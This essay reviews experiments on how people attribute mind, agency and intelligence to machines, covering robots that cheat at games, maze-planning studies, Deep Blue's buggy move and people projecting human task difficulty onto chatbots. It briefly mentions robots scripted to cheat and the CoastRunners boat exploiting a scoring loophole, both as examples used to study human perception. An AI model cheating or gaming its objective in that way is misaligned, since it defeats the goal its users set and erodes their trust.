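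Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at seven tasks, one of which was to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the participants saw the robot drop the giraffe on the way, and the others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away. The giraffe didn't end up in the box in either version, but on a five-point scale people gave the throwing robot 2.80 for agency, meaning control over what it did, and the dropping robot 2.12.

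Participants also found the throwing robots less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for this statistically, the difference in perceived agency shrank but did not disappear, suggesting that unpredictability was only part of the explanation. They measured everything at the same time, so they could not establish what caused what. The comparison is still useful because it resembles the difference between a malfunction and a loophole. A boat with a broken engine is like the robot that drops the giraffe, while a boat that leaves the race to circle in a lagoon looks more like the robot that throws it.

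In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, falsely announced that it had won, or changed its hand gesture after seeing that it had lost. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) recounts that people treated the cheating robots more like agents than the fair one, especially the robot that changed its gesture. A false announcement is easier to explain as a malfunction than a change of gesture is.

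Litoiu and colleagues followed this up in 2015 with robots that changed their gesture to win, tie or lose. People were more likely to see an agent in the robot that cheated to win than in any of the others. Surprise alone cannot explain this, because a robot that cheats to lose is at least as odd. The act may also have to serve a goal the robot could plausibly have, or it may have to hurt the person watching. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the human lost whenever the robot cheated to win. Earlier work had found that people tend to attribute bad events, as well as unexpected ones, to somebody's intentions.

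Yasuda and colleagues tested whether other rude behaviour had the same effect as cheating. They had 80 people play 30 rounds against a robot that, in two of the rounds, either cheated, swore, insulted the player or, for comparison, stopped to stretch its hand. The cheating, swearing and insults all provoked strong reactions at the time. Players who met the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words during the two rounds in which it cheated. The figure was 15% for the insulting robot, 10% for the swearing robot and 7% for the stretching robot, the share expected if people talked evenly across all 30 rounds.

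After the game, only the cheating robot came across as an agent significantly more often than the stretching one. It did not differ significantly from the cursing and insulting robots, so the experiment does not prove that cheating has a stronger effect than other rude behaviour. Those two robots repeated their lines word for word, which may have made them seem more mechanical.

That robot did have a mind behind it, because a person in another room was operating it without the players' knowledge. Asimo's random answers also raised ratings of mind, although nothing had planned them. People's impressions of mind therefore don't reliably show whether behaviour was planned.

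### How strong the impression is

The ratings in most of these studies are low. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02, about a sixth of the way up. Most participants who rated an unpredictable gadget seem to have thought it had little or no mind, and slightly less often that it had none. Four of the 23 people in the scanner gave every gadget the lowest possible rating. In the giraffe experiment, 35% of all answers were flat denials. The figure was 44% among people who saw robots drop things and 26% among those who saw them throw things away.

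Even the low ratings may be somewhat inflated. Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out that asking whether a robot appears to have a mind of its own can suggest that it should. This would affect both groups, so it explains the overall level of the ratings better than the difference between the groups.

Another problem is that people say a shopping trolley has "a mind of its own" when it won't go where they push it. A student who said this about an unreliable computer might only have meant that it was unreliable, in which case the correlation of 0.52 shows little more than that students answered consistently. The second group's question, about beliefs and desires, is harder to read this way, and its correlation was weaker. The gadget experiment is less open to this objection, because people were told to answer literally and the ratings included consciousness and emotion, but it also produced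 one of the smallest differences.

Most of the studies used small samples, and many of the participants were students. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, and when researchers mainly publish statistically significant results, the published effects tend to be too large. The effect runs in the same direction across several different methods, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident. Unpredictability probably makes people somewhat more inclined to see a mind in a machine, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

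All of these experiments also predate ChatGPT. Their participants judged alarm clocks, toys and robots with a few stock phrases. A fluent chatbot may remind people of a person even when it does nothing unexpected, so surprise could matter less than it did for Clocky.

### A mind is not the same as ability

People can see a mind in a machine without thinking that it works well. Participants in the gadget experiment attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable gadgets than to the predictable ones, but rated them as less efficient (3.34 against 4.11 out of 7). Asimo's unpredictability had no significant effect on how efficient it seemed. In the giraffe experiment, ratings of agency were almost uncorrelated (0.08) with ratings of qualities such as strength, efficiency and usefulness. Someone who shouts at a crashing computer has taken the second step of the lay inference, but is unlikely to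 take the third and call the computer intelligent.

Two of the experiments measured perceived intelligence directly. Mubin and Bartneck found no effect of unpredictability on how intelligent their Lego robots seemed, though with 23 participants they could easily have missed one. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship, in which each player tries to sink the opponent's hidden ships. One player, called Kevin, was either a man or a robot. Each viewer saw Kevin play one game honestly and cheat in another by moving a ship out of the line of fire and declaring the shot a miss.

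The 179 people in the final sample rated Kevin's intelligence and cleverness on a seven-point scale. Cheating raised the robot's average from 4.95 to 5.22 and lowered the man's from 4.68 to 4.48. The researchers suggest that viewers found cheating novel and surprising in a robot, and so gave it credit for being clever. They did not measure surprise, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. The robot's gain was small, about a quarter of a point. Cheating had a far larger effect on trust, lowering the robot's trustworthiness rating from 5.63 to 2.36.

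Of these results, Ullman and colleagues' is the closest to the third step, from a planned act to an intelligent system. Together with the gadget experiment, it suggests that people may credit a surprising machine with intelligence when the surprising behaviour helps the machine get something, but not when it is just a nuisance. If so, whether people thought the CoastRunners boat was clever or broken would depend on whether they noticed its high score or only that it was on fire.

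None of these researchers asked about the fourth step, whether the machine would do well at other tasks. A viewer who thought Kevin the robot was clever for hiding a ship might have expected it to be good at chess too, or might have thought it could do only that one thing.

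## How people judge intelligence from plans and from results

The people who watched the Battleship videos thought the robot slightly more intelligent when it cheated. They may have admired its plan, since moving a ship out of the line of fire makes sense for a player who wants to win. Or they may just have noticed that the cheating worked. It is usually hard to tell whether people are judging the plan or the result, because good plans tend to end well. Researchers have separated the two by showing people good plans that fail through bad luck and bad plans that happen to succeed.

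### A good plan with bad luck

Suppose a mouse is looking for a treat in a maze with two rooms. It knows the layout but not where the treat is. The large room has eight squares and the small room has two, and the treat is equally likely to be on any of the ten. The mouse starts two steps from each doorway, and from a doorway it can see the whole room.

A mouse that tries the large room first has an 80% chance of spotting the treat after two steps. Otherwise it has to walk back and across to the other doorway, which makes six steps in all. On average it needs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 steps. A mouse that tries the small room first needs 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 steps on average.

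Suppose the treat is in the small room. The mouse with the good plan takes six steps to find it, and the mouse with the bad plan takes two. An observer who judges by results will think the mouse with the bad plan is cleverer, while one who judges by plans will choose the other mouse because it made the better choice given what it knew.

### Working backwards from a path

To judge a plan, an observer has to infer the thinking that produced it. One theory of how people do this is called inverse planning. A planner starts with beliefs and a goal and chooses actions. The observer sees only the actions and works backwards to the beliefs, goal and level of planning skill that would make those actions likely.

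A formal version of the theory needs a rule for how a mouse with a given level of skill behaves. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, used one called softmax:

P(action) = exp(value of the action ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(value ÷ τ) over all available actions

The value of an action is how good it looks given the mouse's beliefs, and τ (tau) is the amount of noise in the mouse's decisions. When τ is close to zero, the mouse always takes the best action, and when τ is very large, it moves at random.

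In the two-room maze, we can set the value of each choice to minus the average number of steps, which is −2.8 for the large room and −5.2 for the small one. A careful mouse with τ = 1 then tries the large room first 92% of the time, and a careless mouse with τ = 10 does so 56% of the time. If an observer starts out thinking both kinds of mouse equally likely, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the mouse is careful from 50% to 62% when it chooses the large room, and lowers it to 16% when it chooses the small one. Whether the mouse then finds the treat should not change these probabilities, because neither kind of mouse knew where it was.

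That changes if the mouse might have known where the treat was. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the mouse can smell the treat, and divides the other 90% equally between careful and careless. If the mouse walks straight to the small room and finds the treat there, the probability that it can smell the treat rises to about 30%. If it does this in five such mazes, the probability rises to about 93%. Judging by results can therefore be reasonable, because repeated success is evidence of an ability the observer can't see.

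Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* that working backwards from actions to beliefs, goals and skill is much harder than planning. Many combinations of these can fit the same actions, so the observer needs to know a lot beforehand about the kind of mind involved.

### The maze experiments

Kryven and colleagues showed 12 people in a laboratory 30 short films of a mouse searching a maze for food. A computer program generated the mouse's paths, some with a nearly ideal planner and others with planners weakened by decision noise or forgetting. The researchers also gave some mice a correct hunch about where the food was, to imitate luck. The instructions told viewers that the food was equally likely to be on any square the mouse had not yet seen. Viewers rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

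Mice that planned well received an average rating of 4.7 when they found the food quickly and 4.6 when they had to search the whole maze. Mice with a lucky hunch averaged 3.9, although they often had shorter paths, and mice that wandered more or less at random averaged 1.6. These viewers mostly judged the quality of the planning, which explained 54% of the variation in the ratings, while the number of moves and of returns to the same square together explained 32%.

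The researchers then ran a similar experiment online with 30 people. This time about half of the films stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the food. Nineteen viewers rated the mice mainly by strategy, and the other 11 mainly by outcome.

| What the film showed | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan, quick success | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Good plan, long search | 4.5 | 3.3 |
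| Lucky hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Good choice, film stops early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice, film stops early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Nearly random wandering | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome group thought a lucky guesser was as intelligent as a good planner who found the food quickly, and much more intelligent than a good planner who didn't. When the film stopped early, they rated good and poor choices about the same.

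Viewers' explanations fit this division. One said they had gone by whether the mouse "checked every nook and cranny", and another by how long it took to find the treat. Two people sorted the explanations into strategy and outcome, and agreed on 27 of the 30. They both classed the same eight viewers as judging by outcome, and those viewers' ratings also put all eight in the outcome group.

Eleven people is a small group, and it isn't clear what they were thinking. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, suggests that they may not have understood the mouse's task and so just counted steps. The 2016 paper raises the possibility that they credited the lucky mice with an invisible skill, such as a sense of smell. That would have meant ignoring the instructions, but it would have been close to the truth, because the program behind a lucky mouse started with the right belief about the food.

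*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments with the same kind of task. Participants used both plans and outcomes as signs of intelligence, and they still judged plans when they did not see the outcome. People may therefore differ in how much weight they give to each, rather than in which one they use.

### When people fall back on results

Those weights correlated with people's scores on tests of cognitive reflection, the ability to check an answer that comes to mind easily but may be wrong. The tests use puzzles like this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much is the ball? Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Kryven also found that people who were good at planning their own way through mazes gave more weight to how efficiently a mouse planned, while weaker planners were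 more likely to judge by the outcome.

Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and rely on outcomes when either is limited. This makes sense, since comparing a path with the best one requires some idea of what the best one is. But the link with cognitive reflection is only a correlation, and people who do well on cognitive reflection puzzles may also have read the instructions more carefully. Kryven and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adults under mental strain found lucky people more likeable, but finding someone likeable is different from thinking them intelligent.

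Context seems to help people make these judgements. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught people a simple programming language in a few minutes. Most had never programmed before. The participants then watched pairs of programs steer a robot through the same maze and chose the "better" program. In some pairs, the robot made exactly the same moves, but one program could solve many more mazes than the other. People chose the more general program 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so at least some of them considered the program as well as the robot's moves.

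In a second experiment, the researchers asked some participants which of two programs would solve more mazes. In some pairs, the programs were about equally general but one was faster in the maze shown, and people picked the faster one 60% of the time. Bigelow and Ullman tentatively suggest that people may use speed as a substitute when they can't see a difference in generality. If so, some people were predicting how a program would do in other mazes from how well it had just done in one, even though they could see its code.

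### Optimisers hide their search

Someone who sees a surprising result from an optimiser usually has much less information than the viewers of the mouse films had. They don't see the program's code or the options it rejected, and they may not know what it was optimising for. If people rely on outcomes when they have little context, they will probably do so here. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used simple mazes that most adults can solve. The viewers also thought they were watching mice, and nobody asked them whether a clever mouse would be good at anything else.

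Judging intelligence by results could mislead people about Karl Sims's falling towers. A viewer who sees only the winning design is like someone who sees only the mouse that guessed right. That viewer could correctly call the tower effective but wrongly conclude that it chose to be tall.

Similarly, people who hear that the CoastRunners boat outscored human players may well decide that it is clever, but they haven't seen the many training attempts that produced the behaviour.

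### Deep Blue's odd move

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played six games against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. He won the first. On move 44 of that game, Deep Blue was already losing and made a strange rook move that lost at once. According to a popular story, Kasparov took the move as a sign of great depth and never recovered his confidence. He lost the match by 3.5 points to 2.5.

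There is good evidence that a bug caused the move. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the idea of a random move nonsense. He changed his mind when another participant quoted a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, in which Hsu attributes the move to a bug. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match.

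The evidence that Kasparov mistook the bug for brilliance is weaker. The statistician Nate Silver popularised the story in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Boyd (2015) quotes Silver's claim that Kasparov thought the odd play "must be a sign of superior intelligence", but adds that nobody will ever fully know how it affected him. *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, by Coldewey, quotes a more cautious Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's builders, as telling Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, repeats Silver's line that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good" and leaves readers to decide whether it is justified. Friedel was on Kasparov's team during the match, so one might expect him to confirm the story if he knew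 it to be true.

Schaeffer and Plaat's (1997) report from the time, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, suggests otherwise. They describe Kasparov as exuberant after the first game and say that Deep Blue's play "exactly matched his expectations". By their account, a quiet bishop move in the second game stunned him. He had expected a computer to go after material with its queen instead, and he even suggested that human players might have been making the moves. He also couldn't understand how a machine capable of that move had missed an "easy" draw later in the same game.

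Schaeffer and Plaat say the explanation was obvious to chess programmers. Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find why the bishop move was better, but not quite far enough to find the draw. The log that Hyatt reproduces shows that the program ranked the queen move first until it searched one level deeper. The queen move's score then dropped from 55 to 32, and the program switched to the bishop move, which scored 37.

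Kasparov was doing something like inverse planning. He had a firm idea of how computers chose their moves, and the bishop move was so unlikely on that idea that he considered a different kind of planner, a person. He knew far more about chess than any layperson, but he was wrong about what a search could do. Even careful reasoning can reach the wrong answer if it leaves out the right explanation. Silver's story about the first game, if true, involves a similar mistake. Kasparov can't have been judging by the outcome, because Deep Blue was losing. He would have been looking for the plan behind the move, and according to Campbell it did not occur to him that a bug might have caused it.

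### AlphaGo's move 37

The commentators who wondered whether AlphaGo's Move 37 was a bug were in much the same position as people watching a maze film that stops early. They could see the choice but not its result, and the plan was too unfamiliar to judge with confidence. AlphaGo went on to win the game, and the move became famous as a brilliant one.

The win alone was weak evidence for that, because a game of Go can last 200 moves or more and a strong player can win despite a bad move. AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol were more informative. They are hard to put down to luck, just as it is hard to believe that a mouse has guessed right in five mazes in a row.

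## How people predict other abilities from one success or failure

AlphaGo's four wins were good evidence that it was strong at Go, but they didn't show what else it could do. The fourth step of the lay inference is to see a machine do one impressive thing and expect it to do other things well. To do this, people need some idea of which abilities go together and which tasks are harder than others. They have learned a good deal about both from watching other people, and experiments suggest that they apply this knowledge to AI.

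### How much a success or failure reveals

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) set out the Ability Model, an account of how people judge each other's performance. The observer assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that each task in the field has a single level of difficulty. In the model, people are more likely to succeed when they are more able or the task is easier. A success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

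The logistic curve, which designers of school tests often use, has these properties:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. (The inequality for failures printed in the paper points the wrong way, but its explanation in words agrees with the curve.)

Suppose an observer thinks a stranger's ability is equally likely to be 2 or 0. On a hard task, with difficulty 2, the abler person succeeds 50% of the time and the less able one 12%, so a success favours high ability by about 4.2 to 1. On an easy task, with difficulty −2, the abler person succeeds 98% of the time and the less able one 88%, so a success favours high ability by only 1.1 to 1. But the abler person fails the easy task just 1.8% of the time, compared with 12% for the less able one, so a failure favours low ability by about 6.6 to 1.

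The observer can then predict how the stranger will do on a medium task, with difficulty 0. Before the observer has seen the stranger do anything, the best estimate is a 69% chance of success.

| What the observer sees | Surprise | Evidence about high ability | Predicted success on a medium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard task | 1.7 bits | 4.2 to 1 for | 81% |
| Success on the easy task | 0.1 bits | 1.1 to 1 for | 70% |
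| Failure on the hard task | 0.5 bits | 1.8 to 1 against | 64% |
| Failure on the easy task | 3.9 bits | 6.6 to 1 against | 55% |

The two most surprising results also change the prediction the most, so someone judging another person on a maths test can reasonably learn more from surprises.

### Human projection

To use the Ability Model on a machine, an observer has to know what the machine finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people mostly use what they know about human difficulty instead, which they call human projection:

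perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The formula describes an observer who starts by guessing that tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for humans, then gets an unreliable hint about what is hard for the AI. λ is larger when the hint is less reliable, so people who know little about a system should project more.

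Suppose that counting the mugs in a photograph has difficulty −2 for people but 2 for a chatbot, and the chatbot gets it wrong. An observer who knows how hard the task is for chatbots will treat the mistake as 1.8-to-1 evidence against high ability. An observer who projects completely, assuming the task is as hard for chatbots as for people, will treat it as 6.6-to-1 evidence, and one who projects halfway will treat it as 4.2-to-1 evidence.

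### Maths problems and ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty poorly predicted an AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

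The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results, and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the average estimate fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT's actual success rate was around 80% at every level of difficulty, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

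How hard a problem is for humans affected participants' estimates for ChatGPT only half as much as their estimates for people. This could mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they thought ChatGPT was so good at maths that difficulty mattered less. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap, because among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for people fell by 3.5 points with difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

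The researchers never mentioned difficulty, but participants had to attempt each problem just before making their prediction, which must have made its difficulty hard to ignore. Someone who only reads a chatbot's answer may think less about how hard the problem was.

The next part of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. About 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the Ability Model predicts, they learned more from successes on hard problems and from failures on easy ones. A success on a problem that 87% of people failed raised the estimate by roughly 13 points more than a success on one that 7% failed. A failure on the easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a failure on the hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also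 have compared the two problems directly. Participants were always predicting ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

Participants' estimates predicted people's results much better than they predicted ChatGPT's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that people predict other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

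### All or nothing

People might stop projecting once they have seen many results instead of one. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 problems in random order and had them choose whether a person or an AI should answer each one. Half were "blue" problems, which people solve 78% of the time, and half were "green" problems, which people solve only 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind. After every choice, participants saw whether their pick had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

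Someone who projects completely can't settle on that plan. On a logistic curve with human ability set to 0, people's success rates put the difficulty of the blue problems at about −1.3 and the green ones at about 1.2. The AI would need an ability of about 1.9 to solve 66% of the green problems, and with that ability it would solve 96% of the blue ones. A participant who had only seen it do green problems would therefore want it to do the blue ones too.

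A participant who had only seen the AI do blue problems would make the opposite mistake. People solve more than 66% of those, so the participant would put the AI's ability at about −0.6 and expect it to solve only 14% of the green problems. That estimate is 52 points too low, while the same rule gives an estimate 30 points too high in the other case.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a more general version. If people project completely, using an AI for only one of two kinds of task is never stable, even when it is the best choice. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because people who never use it don't see evidence that they have underrated it.

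In the experiment, the AI was presented to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The same AI was presented to others as a "black box", with no reference to anything human. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the humanlike version to make people project more. Of the 59 people in the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black box group.

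This supports the theory, but most participants in both groups found the plan that complete projectors could never have settled on. Sixty results were evidently enough for them to notice that the AI was better at one colour than the other. The mistake of handing everything to the AI would also lower the score only slightly. On the final 20 problems, the AI alone would get 13.2 right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best plan and 10.1 for people alone.

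These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In the first, with 309 people, fewer participants gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but the black-box group was no more likely to choose the best plan. The researchers suspected that people had misjudged which problems were hard, so in the second round they labelled the blue problems "grade school" and the green ones "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but a strange black box might make people cautious for reasons unrelated to projection.

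### Mistakes no person would make

The third experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these mistakes are more understandable than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, the users wanted the same thing, and other parents rated the two answers equally useless but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to have made one of the two mistakes.

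They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more understandable mistakes and half saw the stranger ones. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and reduced trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

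Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. With so few users, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents read too much into the strange mistakes. Dewey chooses its answers by a measure of similarity that differs from a person's, and most of its answers are very useful. This is plausible, but the experiment only shows that parents reacted to the kind of mistake. To show that the parents overreacted, the researchers would have to compare the accuracy of chatbots that make strange mistakes with the accuracy of chatbots that make understandable ones.

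Projection may help explain why some studies find that people trust machines too much, while others find algorithm aversion, a tendency to abandon a program after seeing it make a mistake. Which reaction people have depends on what they see first. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people tended to decide that a language model simply could or could not do something, and in which people who encountered a system's weaknesses early went on to underestimate it.

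An observer who notices only that the boat in CoastRunners never finishes the race may see failure at an easy task and expect the program to do badly at others, while one who notices its high score may see success at a hard task and expect the program to do very well at others. Both would be judging the program's other abilities by one result, and both could be wrong.

### Which abilities people link

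The Ability Model covers tasks within one field, such as maths. But people who see a chatbot solve an equation may also wonder whether it can give legal advice. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences across fields. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule people use to predict, from a system's answer to one question, how well it will answer another.

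Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets used to test language models, covering school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. The survey did not name any model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 judgements in this way. Because they looked for pairs that changed estimates, the judgements are better evidence of which inferences people make than of how often they make them.

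The researchers then tested the trained BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right managed 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same set raised this to 69%. People's inferences are therefore fairly predictable, and they depend on more than the subject.

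GPT-4 scored only 64%. Vafa and colleagues suggest that as language models grow, they may lose some of the information about how people generalise, but the comparison was uneven because BERT had learned from more than 18,000 judgements and GPT-4 from ten examples.

BERT's predictions give some idea of which subjects people connect. If a model answered a chemistry question wrongly, people would probably change their minds about how it would do on a question about metabolism. A right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their view of the model's arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour would make little difference to what they expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one would be more likely to. This fits the Ability Model, in which easy failures reveal more than easy successes. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance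 of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some inferences from one ability to another seem natural to people but don't hold for machines. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly calculated a quantity in economics and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one footballer's position through a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

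### One machine, one ability

People may expect an AI's abilities in different areas to go together more than a person's do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimate how a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either another person or an AI, and the researchers chose human and AI partners with similar scores on each topic. Among participants who were regularly told their partner's scores, estimates for different topics were much more strongly correlated for AI partners than for human ones. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias.

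Their results are also some evidence against human projection. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected another person to do badly too, but participants expected about the same score from an AI however well they thought they had done. People may project less for trivia than for maths because they think of trivia as something a machine just looks up. If so, how much people project depends on how they imagine the machine doing the task.

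*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's opinions of an AI carry over between quite different tasks. In random order, 240 participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on pictures, and participants saw the correct answer after each of ten attempts. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next.

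Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since the three tasks used the same assistant, and a user who doesn't know how its abilities are related can reasonably expect a good assistant to be good at several things. The participants were wrong about this assistant, but the researchers had fixed its accuracy in advance.

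Within each task, participants changed their minds only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, given what they had said about how a single right or wrong answer would affect them. People can therefore read too much into an earlier success when they move to a new task and still learn too slowly from the results there.

### Why a better model could do worse

If people choose what to use a model for, its usefulness depends partly on whether they can tell what it is good at. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind.

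Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user correctly sees that the first model is only reliable at arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model seems good at all maths, so the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model can do everything the first can, but its accuracy in use is 67% instead of 100%. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with the first model.

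Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models using BERT's estimates of what people would believe about them. A model scored higher if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). The researchers also scored the models for a cautious user, who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it was right. For this user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 versus 0.379).

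Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gap between the models is tiny when wrong answers are weighted this heavily. The score is then close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model got wrong. People would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. The score also depends little on how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer. The imaginary example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these results are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

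### Do people and newer models find the same things hard?

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. If their mistakes have also become more like people's, human projection works better for them than it did for ChatGPT 3.5.

On written tasks, how difficult people find a task is now a fair guide to how well models will do. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, and finds a correlation of 0.52 between people's performance and the models' average performance. For GPT-5 alone, the correlation was 0.47. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models generally do better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solve. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong, so someone who predicted its performance from human difficulty would have badly underestimated it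 on those puzzles.

People and language models make some similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on pairs of everyday reasoning problems that differed by a single word. Changing that word often shifted the accuracy of people and models in the same direction. People who do well on one problem can therefore fail a nearly identical one, as Llama-2 did with the footballers, even though the two are equally hard under the Ability Model.

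Other written tasks show no such link. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines results on how well language models mark students' short answers. Agreement between human markers, one measure of how hard the marking is, did not reliably predict how well the models did.

Images are a bigger problem for projection. In *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), models' accuracy on written reasoning fell steadily as the questions got harder for people, but on visual reasoning it stayed much the same. The negative correlation between human and model accuracy in *Humanity's First Exam* also suggests this, but the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates it. They kept only questions that some model had failed, and dropped any family of questions if fewer than three in four people could solve the original. This removed many questions that were easy for both people and models, and many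 that were hard for both.

A correlation of about 0.5 makes human difficulty a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a model. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because a user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid projection's mistakes but might take much longer to find out what an AI was good for. Projecting first and then checking the results is probably the better strategy for a chatbot that answers written questions, but a user would do better to start by checking when the chatbot reads photographs.

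## Intelligence, agency and consciousness in the public's view of AI

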